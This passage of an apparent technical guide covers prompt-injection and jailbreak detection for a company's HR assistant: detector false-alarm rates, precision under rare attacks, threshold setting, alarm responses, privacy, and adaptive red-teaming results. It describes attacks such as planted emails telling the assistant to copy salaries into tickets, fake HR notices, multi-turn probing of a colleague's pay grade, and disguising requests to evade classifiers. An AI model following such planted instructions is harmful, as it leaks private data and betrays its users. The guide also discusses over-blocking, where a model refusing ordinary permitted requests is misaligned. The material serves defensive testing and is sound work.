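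A separate call to a large model also produces false alarms. GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 of the general models, about 91 out of 100, but flagged 14 to 15% of clean pages. GPT-5.5 flagged 19 to 21%. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4 to 5% but missed more attacks.

Chen and colleagues trained a detector with 0.8 billion parameters on the page pairs to score each attacked page higher than its clean copy. Because the two pages are otherwise the same, the detector can't succeed by associating attacks with certain subjects. On HTML pages, it reached an F1 of 98.3 and flagged 1.35% of clean pages. On Markdown pages, its F1 was 93.3 and it flagged 7.4% of clean pages. It cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $18.95 to $180.61 for the leading general models.

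This detector was trained on pages from the same collection used to test it, so Liu's findings suggest it would do worse on helpdesk output. Four of the researchers work only at Perplexity, which makes an AI browser, and the benchmark's pages come from a deployed browser agent. Still, the comparison shows what a small model can do when it is trained on the kind of content it will check.

The format also affected which attacks the general models found. For attacks that reassigned the model's role or altered its preferences, detection rates were about 14 to 16 percentage points lower in Markdown, even though the whole injection was still there. For plain orders to ignore previous instructions, the drop was about 4 points. GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.7% of attacks in its best single format and 87.7% when a flag in any of three formats counted. Checking each page in all three formats would also add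 false alarms, but the researchers did not report the false alarm rate for the combination.

### Choosing a detector for the company's assistant

The company can adapt Liu's method to its own systems. It first writes down a few hundred typical requests and the correct tool calls for each, such as searching the travel policy or reading the latest five emails. A program then makes those calls in a test copy of the systems, without the model, and saves exactly what the assistant would receive, including field names. Somebody has to check that the test copy contains no real attacks. If the test copy includes employees' email, the company needs their agreement and should run the candidates on its own servers.

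A 1% false-positive rate on 300 harmless texts allows only three false alarms, so a few strange emails could decide which detector looks best. With 2,000 texts, the limit is twenty. Some of the harmless texts should be chosen because they resemble injections, such as the phishing guide, a policy that replaces an older one, and booking emails that ask the reader to confirm within a day. The company should report results on these texts separately, because they may be rare overall, but an IT employee who works with phishing reports will see them every day.

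Next, the company plants instructions wherever an outsider could write, such as an email's subject or body or a ticket's description. Some should be to take an action, such as copying salaries into a ticket. Others should be to change an answer, such as the hotel limit, or to do an unrelated task. The program repeats the same calls and labels an output as injected if it differs from the clean run. Before each run, it must reset the test copy and its clock, or a new ticket number would make a harmless output look injected.

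The company should run every candidate according to its developers' instructions, including those for splitting long texts, and ask the developers what data they trained it on. If that data includes a public benchmark, a high score on that benchmark means little. The company's own tickets avoid this problem because no developer has trained on them.

Suppose two detectors give these results, with each threshold set to flag 1% of the harmless texts of that kind. The numbers are invented.

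| | Detector A | Detector B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injected emails caught, of 100 | 41 | 88 |
| Injected tickets caught, of 100 | 92 | 35 |

Detector A has the higher average but misses more than half the injected emails, so the company can use B for email and A for tickets. It should break these results down by language and by what the attack asks for. If B's twelve missed emails all try to put salaries in a ticket, B may be the wrong choice despite its score. A judge that receives the employee's request might catch those emails. The company can test the judge on the same twelve, as long as it also counts the judge's false alarms.

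It should then estimate how many requests the false alarms would interrupt. If a request involves four texts and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 3.9% of requests will have at least one. At 6,000 messages a day, that could affect up to 236 requests.

Besides raising false alarms, a detector can keep the assistant from completing tasks that contain an attack. In Dhouib and colleagues' test with Gemma, Prompt Guard 2 reduced successful attacks from 39.5% to 16.1%, but the share of attacked tasks that the assistant completed also fell, from 64.0% to 42.9%. This is likely because discarding a flagged email also discards the information the user needed from it. The company should therefore run some requests from start to finish with the detector in place and count how many the assistant completes.

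User messages need a separate test that includes both real employee questions and direct injections, such as fake HR notices. The best detector for them may be one that did badly on tickets. The company should also repeat the tool-output test whenever the helpdesk software changes its format, since field names alone tripled PIGuard's false-positive rate.

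## Setting thresholds and deciding what happens when a check fires

A detector that flags only 1% of harmless messages can still be wrong in more than nine alarms out of ten. Suppose a large company's assistant receives 100,000 messages a day, and 100 of them are attacks. If the detector catches 80% of attacks, it raises 80 correct alarms. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless messages, which adds 999 false alarms, so

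precision = 80 / (80 + 999) ≈ 7.4%

At two minutes per alarm, reading one day's alarms would take 36 hours.

### Precision when attacks are rare

Let π be the share of messages that are attacks, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. Then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

With a recall of 80%, the formula gives these values:

| Attacks | Precision at a 1% false-positive rate | Precision at 0.1% |
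| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 89.9% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 44.7% | 89.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.4% | 44.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 7.4% |

The detector performs equally well in every row, and its AUROC would be the same. A company rarely knows how common attacks are, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision across a range of plausible attack rates.

Published tests mostly resemble the top row. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki examined eleven evaluations in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test data. They then trained a simple detector on records of the tools an agent had called. It had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise 12.2 false alarms for every correct one.

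Precision also depends on the kind of harmless traffic. At the same 2%, that detector's precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks. An IT department that regularly discusses phishing will therefore get lower precision than the travel desk from the same detector at the same threshold.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports a similar drop for an injection detector with an F1 above 0.98. Its precision was 89.3% when one in ten messages was an attack and 7.0% when one in a thousand was.

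### DeepContext's precision recalculated

When Albrethsen and colleagues measured DeepContext's precision of 0.86 and recall of 0.83, about a fifth of the test conversations were attacks (210, against 800 harmless ones). The false-positive rate follows from these figures:

- Correct alarms: 0.83 × 210 ≈ 174
- All alarms: 174 / 0.86 ≈ 203
- False alarms: 203 − 174 ≈ 28 (before rounding)
- False-positive rate: 28 / 800 ≈ 3.5%

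With one attack in 1,000 sessions, precision would be

(0.001 × 0.83) / (0.001 × 0.83 + 0.999 × 0.035) ≈ 2.3%

That is about 43 harmless sessions flagged for every attack caught. This ratio is calculated from rounded figures rather than measured directly. The rounding matters little, but the false-positive rate is based on only 28 false alarms, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4% to 5%, which would put precision between about 1.6% and 3.3%. The calculation also assumes that the company's harmless conversations are similar to those in the test.

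### How false alarms add up over a session

A detector that checks each message has several chances to raise a false alarm in one session. If it flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, the share of harmless eight-turn sessions with at least one alarm is

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 7.7%

Errors usually aren't independent, because the messages in a session share a user, a subject and a vocabulary. A tracker that rereads earlier turns may also react to the same phrase repeatedly. If the detector flagged either every message in a session or none, only 1% of sessions would have alarms, with eight in each.

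False alarm rates can depend strongly on the subject. Shire and Kim ran a word-frequency detector on 250 harmless texts from each of four fields. It flagged 25.2% of the legal texts, 1.2% of the financial ones, 0.4% of the computer code and none of the medical texts, an average of 6.7%. If employees had eight-turn sessions on these subjects equally often, someone using only the average would expect an alarm in 43% of sessions. Calculating each subject separately gives about 26% overall, with 90% for legal sessions and zero for medical ones.

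This is a problem for rules such as "end the session after three alarms". At the average false-alarm rate, such a rule would end only 1.3% of harmless sessions, but it would end about a third of them for employees with legal questions. Three alarms about the same subject may be one mistake repeated, so the company should count false alarms by session and department as well as by message.

### Choosing a threshold

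The company should first run the check silently on real traffic, recording its scores without acting on them. Oracle's guardrail product offers an Inform mode for this, as well as a Block mode. A silent run can expose mistakes that would otherwise annoy people every day. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a check that looked for repeated boilerplate as a sign of fabricated content. On its first silent run, it flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. The developers corrected the rule the same day, and the check then ran for 26 days without an alarm. That is good evidence against further systematic false alarms, but it doesn't show that the check would catch a real fabrication.

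At 6,000 messages a day, the company would collect 60,000 in ten working days. Some will be attacks, and reviewers have to remove them before the company uses the messages to set a threshold that meets its false-positive limit. A limit of 0.1% would allow 60 alarms, and if one message in 1,000 is an attack, there would also be about 60 attacks. If 48 of the 60 alarms were attacks, only 12 would be false, and the threshold would be much higher than the company intended. Reviewers need to read only the highest-scoring messages, since the rest don't affect the threshold.

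Reading the alarms also shows what kind of harmless text causes them. Shire and Kim found that retraining a detector on similar harmless examples written for the purpose can fix the wrong cases. After they added 419 examples that resembled attacks, the best detector's false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on other specially written examples, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on security-related prompts from public collections. Real false alarms from the silent run might make better training examples, although the researchers didn't test that.

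The company should base the false-positive limit on how many false alarms it can tolerate. If HR and IT can together review 20 alarms a day, the limit for alarms that need review is 20 out of 6,000 daily messages, or about 0.33%. The company then sorts the first week's 30,000 messages by score, leaving out the known attacks, and sets the threshold so that about 100 of them exceed it.

The second week's messages test the threshold. About 100 should exceed it again, give or take 20 or more because false alarms cluster. If 180 do, the threshold was fitted too closely to the first week or the traffic has changed. Drawing the two samples from different employees is better still, because otherwise one person who asks the same odd question every morning could influence both.

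A small sample can't confirm that a detector meets a strict limit on false positives. If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless texts, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged none of 825 harmless sessions. Its false-positive rate could be as high as 0.4%, so if 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision could be as low as 77%.

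A threshold chosen to catch a certain share of test attacks can cause far more false alarms than expected. Mishra and colleagues first set the threshold for CRA-Net, their small neural network, to catch 90% of synthetic attacks, and it flagged 80% of 1,000 ordinary chats. When they set it to flag at most 5% of those chats, it caught 64% of the attacks. The second threshold is a more realistic starting point, but they measured its false-positive rate on the same 1,000 chats they used to choose it. The company should confirm its own threshold on chats it didn't use to set it.

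The company should run the planted attacks from its detector tests only after it has set the threshold, then count how many score above it. If the detector catches too few, the company needs a better detector or a second, lower threshold with a milder response.

### Repeating the procedure after a change

A threshold applies to only one version of a detector. When Shire and Kim trained the same detector five times, changing only the random starting point, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. Each version performed about equally well at its own threshold. Oracle advises customers to pin a guardrail's version or review any change to it. The company should do the same for the main model, since a new model may word its answers and search requests differently.

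New tools can make detectors even less reliable. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of familiar tools from their detectors to simulate an agent using new ones. With thresholds unchanged, the simple detector's false-positive rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7%. The rate for another detector, which used the order of the tool calls, rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. The company could cause a similar failure by connecting the assistant to a new booking system.

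A steady number of alarms is poor evidence that a detector still works. Abbasi and colleagues used 200 unlabelled sessions from a new domain to adjust thresholds until the detectors raised as many alarms as before. The simple detector still flagged 22 to 31% of harmless sessions, and the one that read the order of calls caught only 12 to 27% of the attacks when 2% of the sessions were hijacked.

A policy change also calls for a new silent run. If HR adds job grades to the pay rule, some answers that were allowed last week become violations, and their old labels are wrong.

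### Matching the response to the evidence and the harm

An alarm doesn't have to mean a block. In Oracle's description, the classifier provides a signal and the application decides what to do with it. The company's assistant has at least seven options:

| Response | Cost to a harmless user | When to use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log the alarm | Some loss of privacy | Any alarm worth studying |
| Remind the model of its rules | Perhaps a more cautious answer | A session that looks unusual |
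| Ask the user's purpose | A few seconds | A request with two likely meanings |
| Withhold one answer | That answer, until she asks HR | A draft that seems to break a rule |
| Remove tool access | She must open the ticket herself | A document that may contain an injection |
| Pass to a person | A wait, and a colleague reads her messages | Serious possible harm, unclear evidence |
| End the session | The conversation and any unfinished work | Repeated, confirmed violations |

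Reminders help some models more than others, and asking the user's purpose helps only if the user is honest.

Let p be the precision of an alarm, H the harm that the response would prevent if the alarm is correct, and C the cost to the user if it is false. A response is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

At DeepContext's recalculated precision of 2.3%, H has to be more than about 43 times C to justify intervening. A question that takes ten seconds to answer would take up about seven minutes of harmless employees' time for every attack caught, which is easy to accept. If ending a session destroyed fifteen minutes of work, they would lose nearly eleven hours for every attack caught. The formula is biased towards intervening because it assumes that the response always prevents the harm.

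Mishra and colleagues recommend starting with a warning and a question about intent, then adding obstacles such as confirmations or narrower document searches, then switching to a more cautious model. They would end the session only if the risk persists. Albrethsen and colleagues suggest reducing the assistant's access to sensitive documents as the risk score rises, or requiring a person's approval. Neither proposal comes with test results.

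A forbidden tool call justifies a block because the call is itself the violation. Suppose the policy says that no text from an HR file may go into a ticket that people outside HR can read. Ordinary code can check the file's label and the list of people who can read the ticket. If the label and the list are correct, there is no doubt whether the call breaks the rule, however rare such calls are. The block also does little harm to an honest employee, because she wasn't allowed to do this anyway.

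Tool-call checks that rely on a language model's judgment are less reliable. AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta, is used to have a model judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. Abbasi and colleagues ran it on recorded sessions from AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks. With Llama 3.3 70B, it flagged 90.0% of the hijacked sessions and 17.3% of the harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, only 9.6% of the flagged sessions would be hijacked ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, that share would be 32.0%. At those rates, the software should ask the employee to confirm a flagged action before blocking it.

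The company can raise precision by running the detector only at riskier moments, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* points out. Suppose only 2,000 of the 100,000 daily messages lead to a tool call involving HR data, and 50 of the 100 attacks are among them. The same detector, with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, would raise 40 correct alarms and about 20 false ones, a precision of 67%. It would miss the other 50 attacks, which need another check.

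A high score alone doesn't justify a severe response. Shire and Kim's best detector gave 32.1% of harmless, security-related texts a score of at least 0.9. The company should use the alarms from its silent run to calculate precision separately for, say, scores of 0.7 to 0.9 and scores above 0.9. If most alarms in the higher group are real attacks, the company can respond more strongly to scores in that range.

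*SIRF* (2026) describes an industrial system in which one model flags users and a second reviews them. The second model automatically escalates the cases it is most confident are bad, about 10% of the total, and releases those it is most confident are harmless. Everyone else stays under the existing controls. Its developers report that the system has run for months with no loss of precision, but they don't publish exact thresholds or absolute volumes.

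### The pay session again

Suppose the company had a session tracker for pay questions with DeepContext's error rates. If all 6,000 daily messages belonged to eight-turn sessions, there would be 750 sessions a day. With one attack in 1,000 sessions, the tracker would catch about three attacks a week and flag about 27 harmless sessions a day. If it ended every session it flagged, employees would soon stop using the assistant.

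In the pay session, an alarm might come at turn 5, when the employee has asked four questions about pay and then asks who works in accounts. The question may be innocent, so the assistant should answer. The software logs the alarm, adds the pay rule to the model's input, and has a judge read each draft answer alongside the whole transcript from then on.

At turn 6 he asks for the credit controller's grade, and the draft answer is "Grade 6". The judge classifies this as revealing Helen Marsh's pay range, so the software withholds the answer and the session continues. Most employees flagged at turn 5 would notice only a short delay from the extra check.

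The software should withhold "No, she's grade 5" too, because a refusal that came only after correct guesses would confirm them.

It should also keep the judge running for several more turns, even if the next question is about a printer. Mishra and colleagues recommend a similar delay so that a user can't clear an alarm with one innocent message. If he rewords the grade question five times, the company can pass the case to somebody in HR. Ending the session would achieve little because he could open a new one.

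### Notices and appeals

The notice at turn 6 could read, "I can't give a colleague's grade here because it could reveal their pay. If you need it for your work, ask HR and quote reference 4471." This explains the rule and gives him another route without accusing him of anything. An employee who sees only "Request blocked" may assume the assistant is broken, or keep rewording a question it will never answer.

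Mishra and colleagues propose attaching a structured explanation to each intervention. The explanation lists the signals that contributed most and summarises the relevant parts of the conversation, but leaves out thresholds and exact signal definitions, which would help an attacker evade detection. The software builds the explanation from its own records, because a model writing freely might invent a reason. The company could give reviewers a fuller version with the score, the threshold, and the detector and policy versions.

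An alarm about a planted instruction needs a different notice, since the employee didn't write the text. The chatbot might tell the employee, "I left one supplier email out of this summary because it appears to contain instructions for me." She can then open the email herself. The notice shouldn't quote the suspicious text, because that would put it back into the conversation for the model to read.

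To appeal, the employee could follow a link in the notice and explain why she needs the answer. A person who knows the policy then reads the rule, the withheld draft and the turns that led to it, and replies within a working day. If she manages Helen and a pay review is open, but the HR system still lists her predecessor as Helen's manager, the reviewer can release the answer and have the record corrected. If several people appeal against the same kind of alarm, the rule or the threshold probably needs changing. Many people will ask a colleague instead of appealing, so a lack of appeals doesn't show that a check is accurate.

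Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as adopted in 2016, limits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the regulation allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's explicit consent, that person has the right to human intervention, to give their side and to contest the decision. Withholding one answer about a pay grade probably doesn't have such an effect, but disciplining somebody because of an alarm might. At a precision of 2.3%, most session alarms are false, so none should go into an employee's personnel file or to a manager until somebody has read the conversation.

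### What session records cost in privacy

Tracking, appeals and threshold setting all require records of what employees wrote. An HR assistant's records are unusually sensitive because people ask it about sick leave, pregnancy and debts. The pay session's record also contains information about Helen Marsh, who took no part in it. Even the silent run, which changes nothing for the user, may expose private messages to a reviewer, so the company should tell employees about it beforehand.

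Article 5 of the GDPR requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. For most sessions, the company might keep only the scores, the detector version and any rule involved, and delete them after 30 days. If an alarm caused an answer to be withheld, the company could keep the relevant turns until the time for an appeal has passed. If it deletes every conversation that didn't trigger an alarm, it can't look for attacks that the detector missed. It may therefore want to keep a small random sample, with names removed and few people allowed to read it.

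Albrethsen and colleagues suggest that companies could monitor DeepContext's hidden state, a list of 2,048 numbers, instead of storing and reading large text logs. This would expose less to a casual reader. But numbers stored under an employee's name still relate to an identifiable person, so they are personal data under the GDPR. They would also be useless in an appeal, because nobody can read the conversation from them.

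## Testing guardrails against attackers who adapt

If an injection detector catches 90 of the 100 attacks in a benchmark, an attacker who finds one of the other ten can send it every time, and the detector will miss it. The 90% is an average over the benchmark, but a determined attacker uses the best attack he can find. Liu therefore calls the fifteen detectors' detection rates on fixed attacks upper bounds.

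The bound applies to attackers who make an effort. Someone who copies an old attack from the internet may succeed less often than the benchmark suggests, because the developers have probably trained the detector on that attack.

### What an attacker learns from a refusal

An employee who sends the assistant a fake HR notice and gets a refusal learns that this wording doesn't work, and he can change one thing and try again. If the refusal names the rule that applied, honest employees can see why they were blocked, but he can also see what to disguise. The company probably has to accept that risk. It doesn't have to show anyone the detector's score, which he could use to check whether each change brought him closer to getting through.

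A supplier who plants instructions in an email gets much less feedback, because he never sees the assistant's reply and learns only whether a salary list arrives. But many detectors are free to download, so he can test different versions on his own copy until one passes, then send that version once. The company would log a single email with a low score.

### Twelve defences under attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, chose an attack to suit each defence and refined it based on the results. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

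| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra wording or marks in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training the model on known attacks | 3 | 96 to 100% |
| Separate detectors | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | Every case for one, 76 to 95% for the other |

The first row includes Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the defenses in that row. The three detectors with attack success rates above 90% were Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor.

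Many of the injections that got past the detectors looked like ordinary business text. A detector that flagged them would also flag a lot of harmless text, which would be a serious problem for an assistant that reads company email. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either.

Keeping the defence secret helped only a little. In the last row, an attacker who knew nothing about the defence succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for one who knew exactly how it worked.

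Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of defences and tasks, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while at least one participant succeeded in every case. A company that tests only with automated attacks may therefore miss weaknesses that people would find.

The tests favoured the attackers, who had plenty of computing power and, against the detectors, saw the score after every attempt. The supplier wouldn't see scores from the company's own system. The benchmarks also differed between defences, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't show that it is the best of the twelve. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth installing because they stop some unsophisticated attacks.

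### A small chance, repeated

An attacker can also succeed without learning anything, by trying often enough. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance, it is about 10%.

Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm. The last column of the table below applies the same calculation to the success rate for one attempt.

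| Attempts | Measured success rate | Expected if independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The measured rate rises more slowly, probably because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks never succeed on half the tasks and succeed 2% of the time on the other half. The average success rate for one attempt is still 1%, but after 100 attempts it is 43%, not 63%, and it can never pass 50%. An attacker who learns from each failure makes the rate rise faster, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

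Repetition also gives the company more chances to notice. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding unnoticed and a 20% chance of raising an alarm, and the company blocks the sender after the first alarm. The chance that the attacker succeeds before the company catches him is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20) ≈ 4.8%

This is far below 63%, even though the detector misses most attempts. It works only if somebody acts on the alarm and the attacker can't switch to a new address. If there are dozens of false alarms for each real one, a reviewer may not get to the real one in time.

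### Constitutional Classifiers

The best evidence that a guardrail can withstand adaptive attackers comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which describes classifiers that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and prohibited content, called a constitution. They used language models to write examples of both kinds and to disguise many of them as attackers would, then trained the classifiers on these examples. One classifier checks the user's message, and the other scores the answer after every token and can stop it partway through.

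To test an early version, the researchers invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws. About 183 actively took part. They tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to all ten prohibited questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. The researchers described the system's design to the testers, told them which of their answers had counted, and offered up to $15,000 per report.

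The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on this, based on usage logs (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions. The best tester got answers as detailed as an unrestricted model's to only six questions across all their reports.

The system in this test also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less computing power and focused on chemical weapons. On a prepared collection of jailbreaks, it cut the success rate from 86% to below 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model. The first system had resisted human testers, but none had attacked this version, and the researchers had set its thresholds using the same jailbreak collection.

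### The 2026 successor

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* attacks on classifiers that used the older design and had a tolerable refusal rate. Testers found four jailbreaks that got answers to all the target questions (now eight) with at least half the detail. They reported spending an average of 27 hours to find each one.

Some of these attacks disguised the answer so that it looked innocent without the question. The new design therefore checks the question and answer together. To save money, it first uses a probe, a very small classifier that works on numbers Claude has already computed while writing. The probe passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier.

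The table compares the versions. An attack counts as a serious flaw if it got at least half the detail on more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Attempts | Serious flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.038% | 150 |
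| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the last system. Its one serious flaw took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a jailbreak that made the system answer all eight questions.

The compute figures are relative to the older classifiers, not to Claude. If the older classifiers added about 24% to the compute needed to run Claude, as in the 2025 paper, the new system adds less than 1%.

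The fall in cost is more certain than the gain in protection. Even if the attempts were independent, one flaw in 198,000 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.01 to 2.8 per 100,000, a range that includes the older design's 1.87. The systems also protected different Claude models, and payments to testers changed between rounds. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

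All the researchers on the 2026 paper work at Anthropic, but they published the flaws in their earlier design, and the bounty gave outsiders a reason to look for more. A customer who rents a model can't copy the probe, which needs access to the model's internal activations, but can check each answer together with its question.

### Why a company policy is harder to protect

Nobody has put a company's own rules through a test of this size, but there are several reasons to expect a worse result.

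Most people who use Claude never ask about nerve agents, so a strict classifier for them rarely gets in the way. Sharma and colleagues found that the extra refusals were more noticeable for questions about chemistry. But an HR assistant gets questions about pay all day, and the allowed ones closely resemble the prohibited ones. Whether an answer is allowed can also depend on who is asking.

Making a weapon takes many steps, and the attacker needs reliable help with most of them. In a simplified model, Sharma and colleagues assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. With ten independent steps, an attacker would get detailed answers to all ten only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). At the company, by contrast, an attacker needs only one answer containing Helen Marsh's salary to succeed completely.

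Disguising a request can also make the model worse at answering it. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such disguises to a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. This loss of accuracy gives some protection against an attacker who needs correct chemistry, but little against one who wants a salary copied into a ticket, because copying takes very little ability.

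Differences in testing may explain some of the gap between Anthropic's results and those of Nasr and colleagues. The bounty hunters didn't receive a score after each attempt, and nobody has published a test of the twelve defences under the bounty's rules. In PBSuite, which did test company rules, automated attackers got models to break many of them over several turns, but most of those models had a policy in the system prompt and no trained classifier.

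The company has some advantages over Anthropic. It knows who its users are, and it can remove the salary file from the search index, whereas Anthropic can't easily remove knowledge of chemistry from Claude. It can also follow Anthropic's example by giving its strictest classifier a narrow job, such as detecting a named person's pay in a helpdesk ticket. Few legitimate tickets contain that, so a low threshold would cause few false alarms.

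### Injection results in 2026 system cards

Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, give prompt injection results by setting and number of attempts. Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and VentureBeat reports its main figures. Opus 5 came out in July, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes its results on Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the results for the model's browser agent.

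| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Extra safeguards | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | Unclear | 0.2% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Unclear | 2.0% |
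| Opus 5, browser, 129 scenarios | Unclear | Unclear | 0% |
| Muse Spark, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Unclear | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Unclear | 20.0% |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting but not when it operated a computer through the screen. There, safeguards stopped some attacks, but an attacker who kept trying still succeeded more than half the time. The company's assistant works in neither setting, so neither result predicts how well it would resist attacks when handling email and tickets.

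Opus 5 did much better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, against which attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 5.5% of cases. This suggests that choosing a more resistant model may help as much as adding a detector. But an attacker who can email a hundred employees can make far more than 15 attempts, and the figures for other companies' models come from Anthropic's own card.

Model rankings can also reverse between tests. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.8% of cases against GPT-5.5 and 5.9% against Claude Sonnet 5. In *BrowseSafe++*, which presented fixed injections in web pages, GPT-5.5 followed about 2% of them and Sonnet 5 about 20%.

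Success rates can also mislead because they can count different things. On its page about browser agents, Anthropic reports that safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4% against an adaptive attacker who had 100 attempts in each test environment. These figures are shares of all attacks. The share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded could be much higher.

### A test plan for the company's assistant

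The company should first define a successful attack by its consequences. A planted email that gets past the detector hasn't harmed anyone if the assistant ignores it.

| Attack | Success | Not a success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A supplier's email asks for salaries | The supplier can read a salary | The summary mentions the request |
| A user pastes a fake HR notice | The answer reveals a colleague's pay | The assistant accepts the notice but withholds the pay |
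| A user asks about pay over eight turns | He can narrow a colleague's pay to a range | He learns the public pay scale |
| Somebody alters a travel page | An employee gets the wrong hotel limit | The search returns the page, but the answer is right |

The tests should run in a copy of the company's systems with invented employees. If each employee has an unusual salary, such as £41,337, a program can search every ticket, email and answer for that figure. People should read a sample of the text the program doesn't flag, because it would miss "a little over forty-one thousand". A judge model can help, but its verdict shouldn't be final. Nasr and colleagues warn that attackers can fool automated graders, and in Anthropic's 2025 test the most successful reports often succeeded more by exploiting the grading than by defeating the classifiers.

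The test has to cover the whole system. In that programme, a programming error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer, so one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak even though the classifier had worked. The company's assistant could have the same fault in the code that streams its answers, and a test of the detector alone would not find it. Testers should also try the assistant while a check is down, to see whether it really stops reading HR files.

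When an attack fails, the company should record what stopped it. If the detector misses a planted email but the ticket tool rejects the call, the permissions worked but the detector needs fixing. Running the same attacks with one check switched off at a time shows how much each contributes. Sharma and colleagues did this with a sample of their testers' prompts. About 14% succeeded against Claude's ordinary safety training alone, 2% when an input classifier was added, and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers.

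The attacks should include long sessions like the pay session and planted documents like those used to choose a detector. Testers should plant some of these documents days before an employee asks about them, because the company checks email and policy pages in advance and the assistant may use the stored result of that check.

Testers need time to adapt their attacks. Four people might spend three days each, working first with only what a real attacker would see, then with the policy, a description of the checks and the detector's scores. The first stage shows how hard the assistant is to break today, and the second shows what would happen if an attacker obtained the detector or had inside help. At least one tester should be an outsider, because people who built the checks tend to try the attacks they already had in mind. An attack program can also run overnight.

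For each goal, the company should record how many attempts and hours the testers needed for their first success, and report success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. It should also record how many attempts they made before anyone responded to an alarm. If the testers work for three days and nobody in IT notices, that is a problem even if no attack succeeded.

A system that blocks everything would pass all of these tests, so the company also needs a few hundred ordinary requests with known correct results, which it runs with the guardrails on and off. Suppose the assistant completes 380 of 400 requests without the guardrails and 352 with them. The guardrails then lower the completion rate by 7 percentage points, and the company can see which requests failed. It should also run some of the same requests with an instruction planted in one of the emails.

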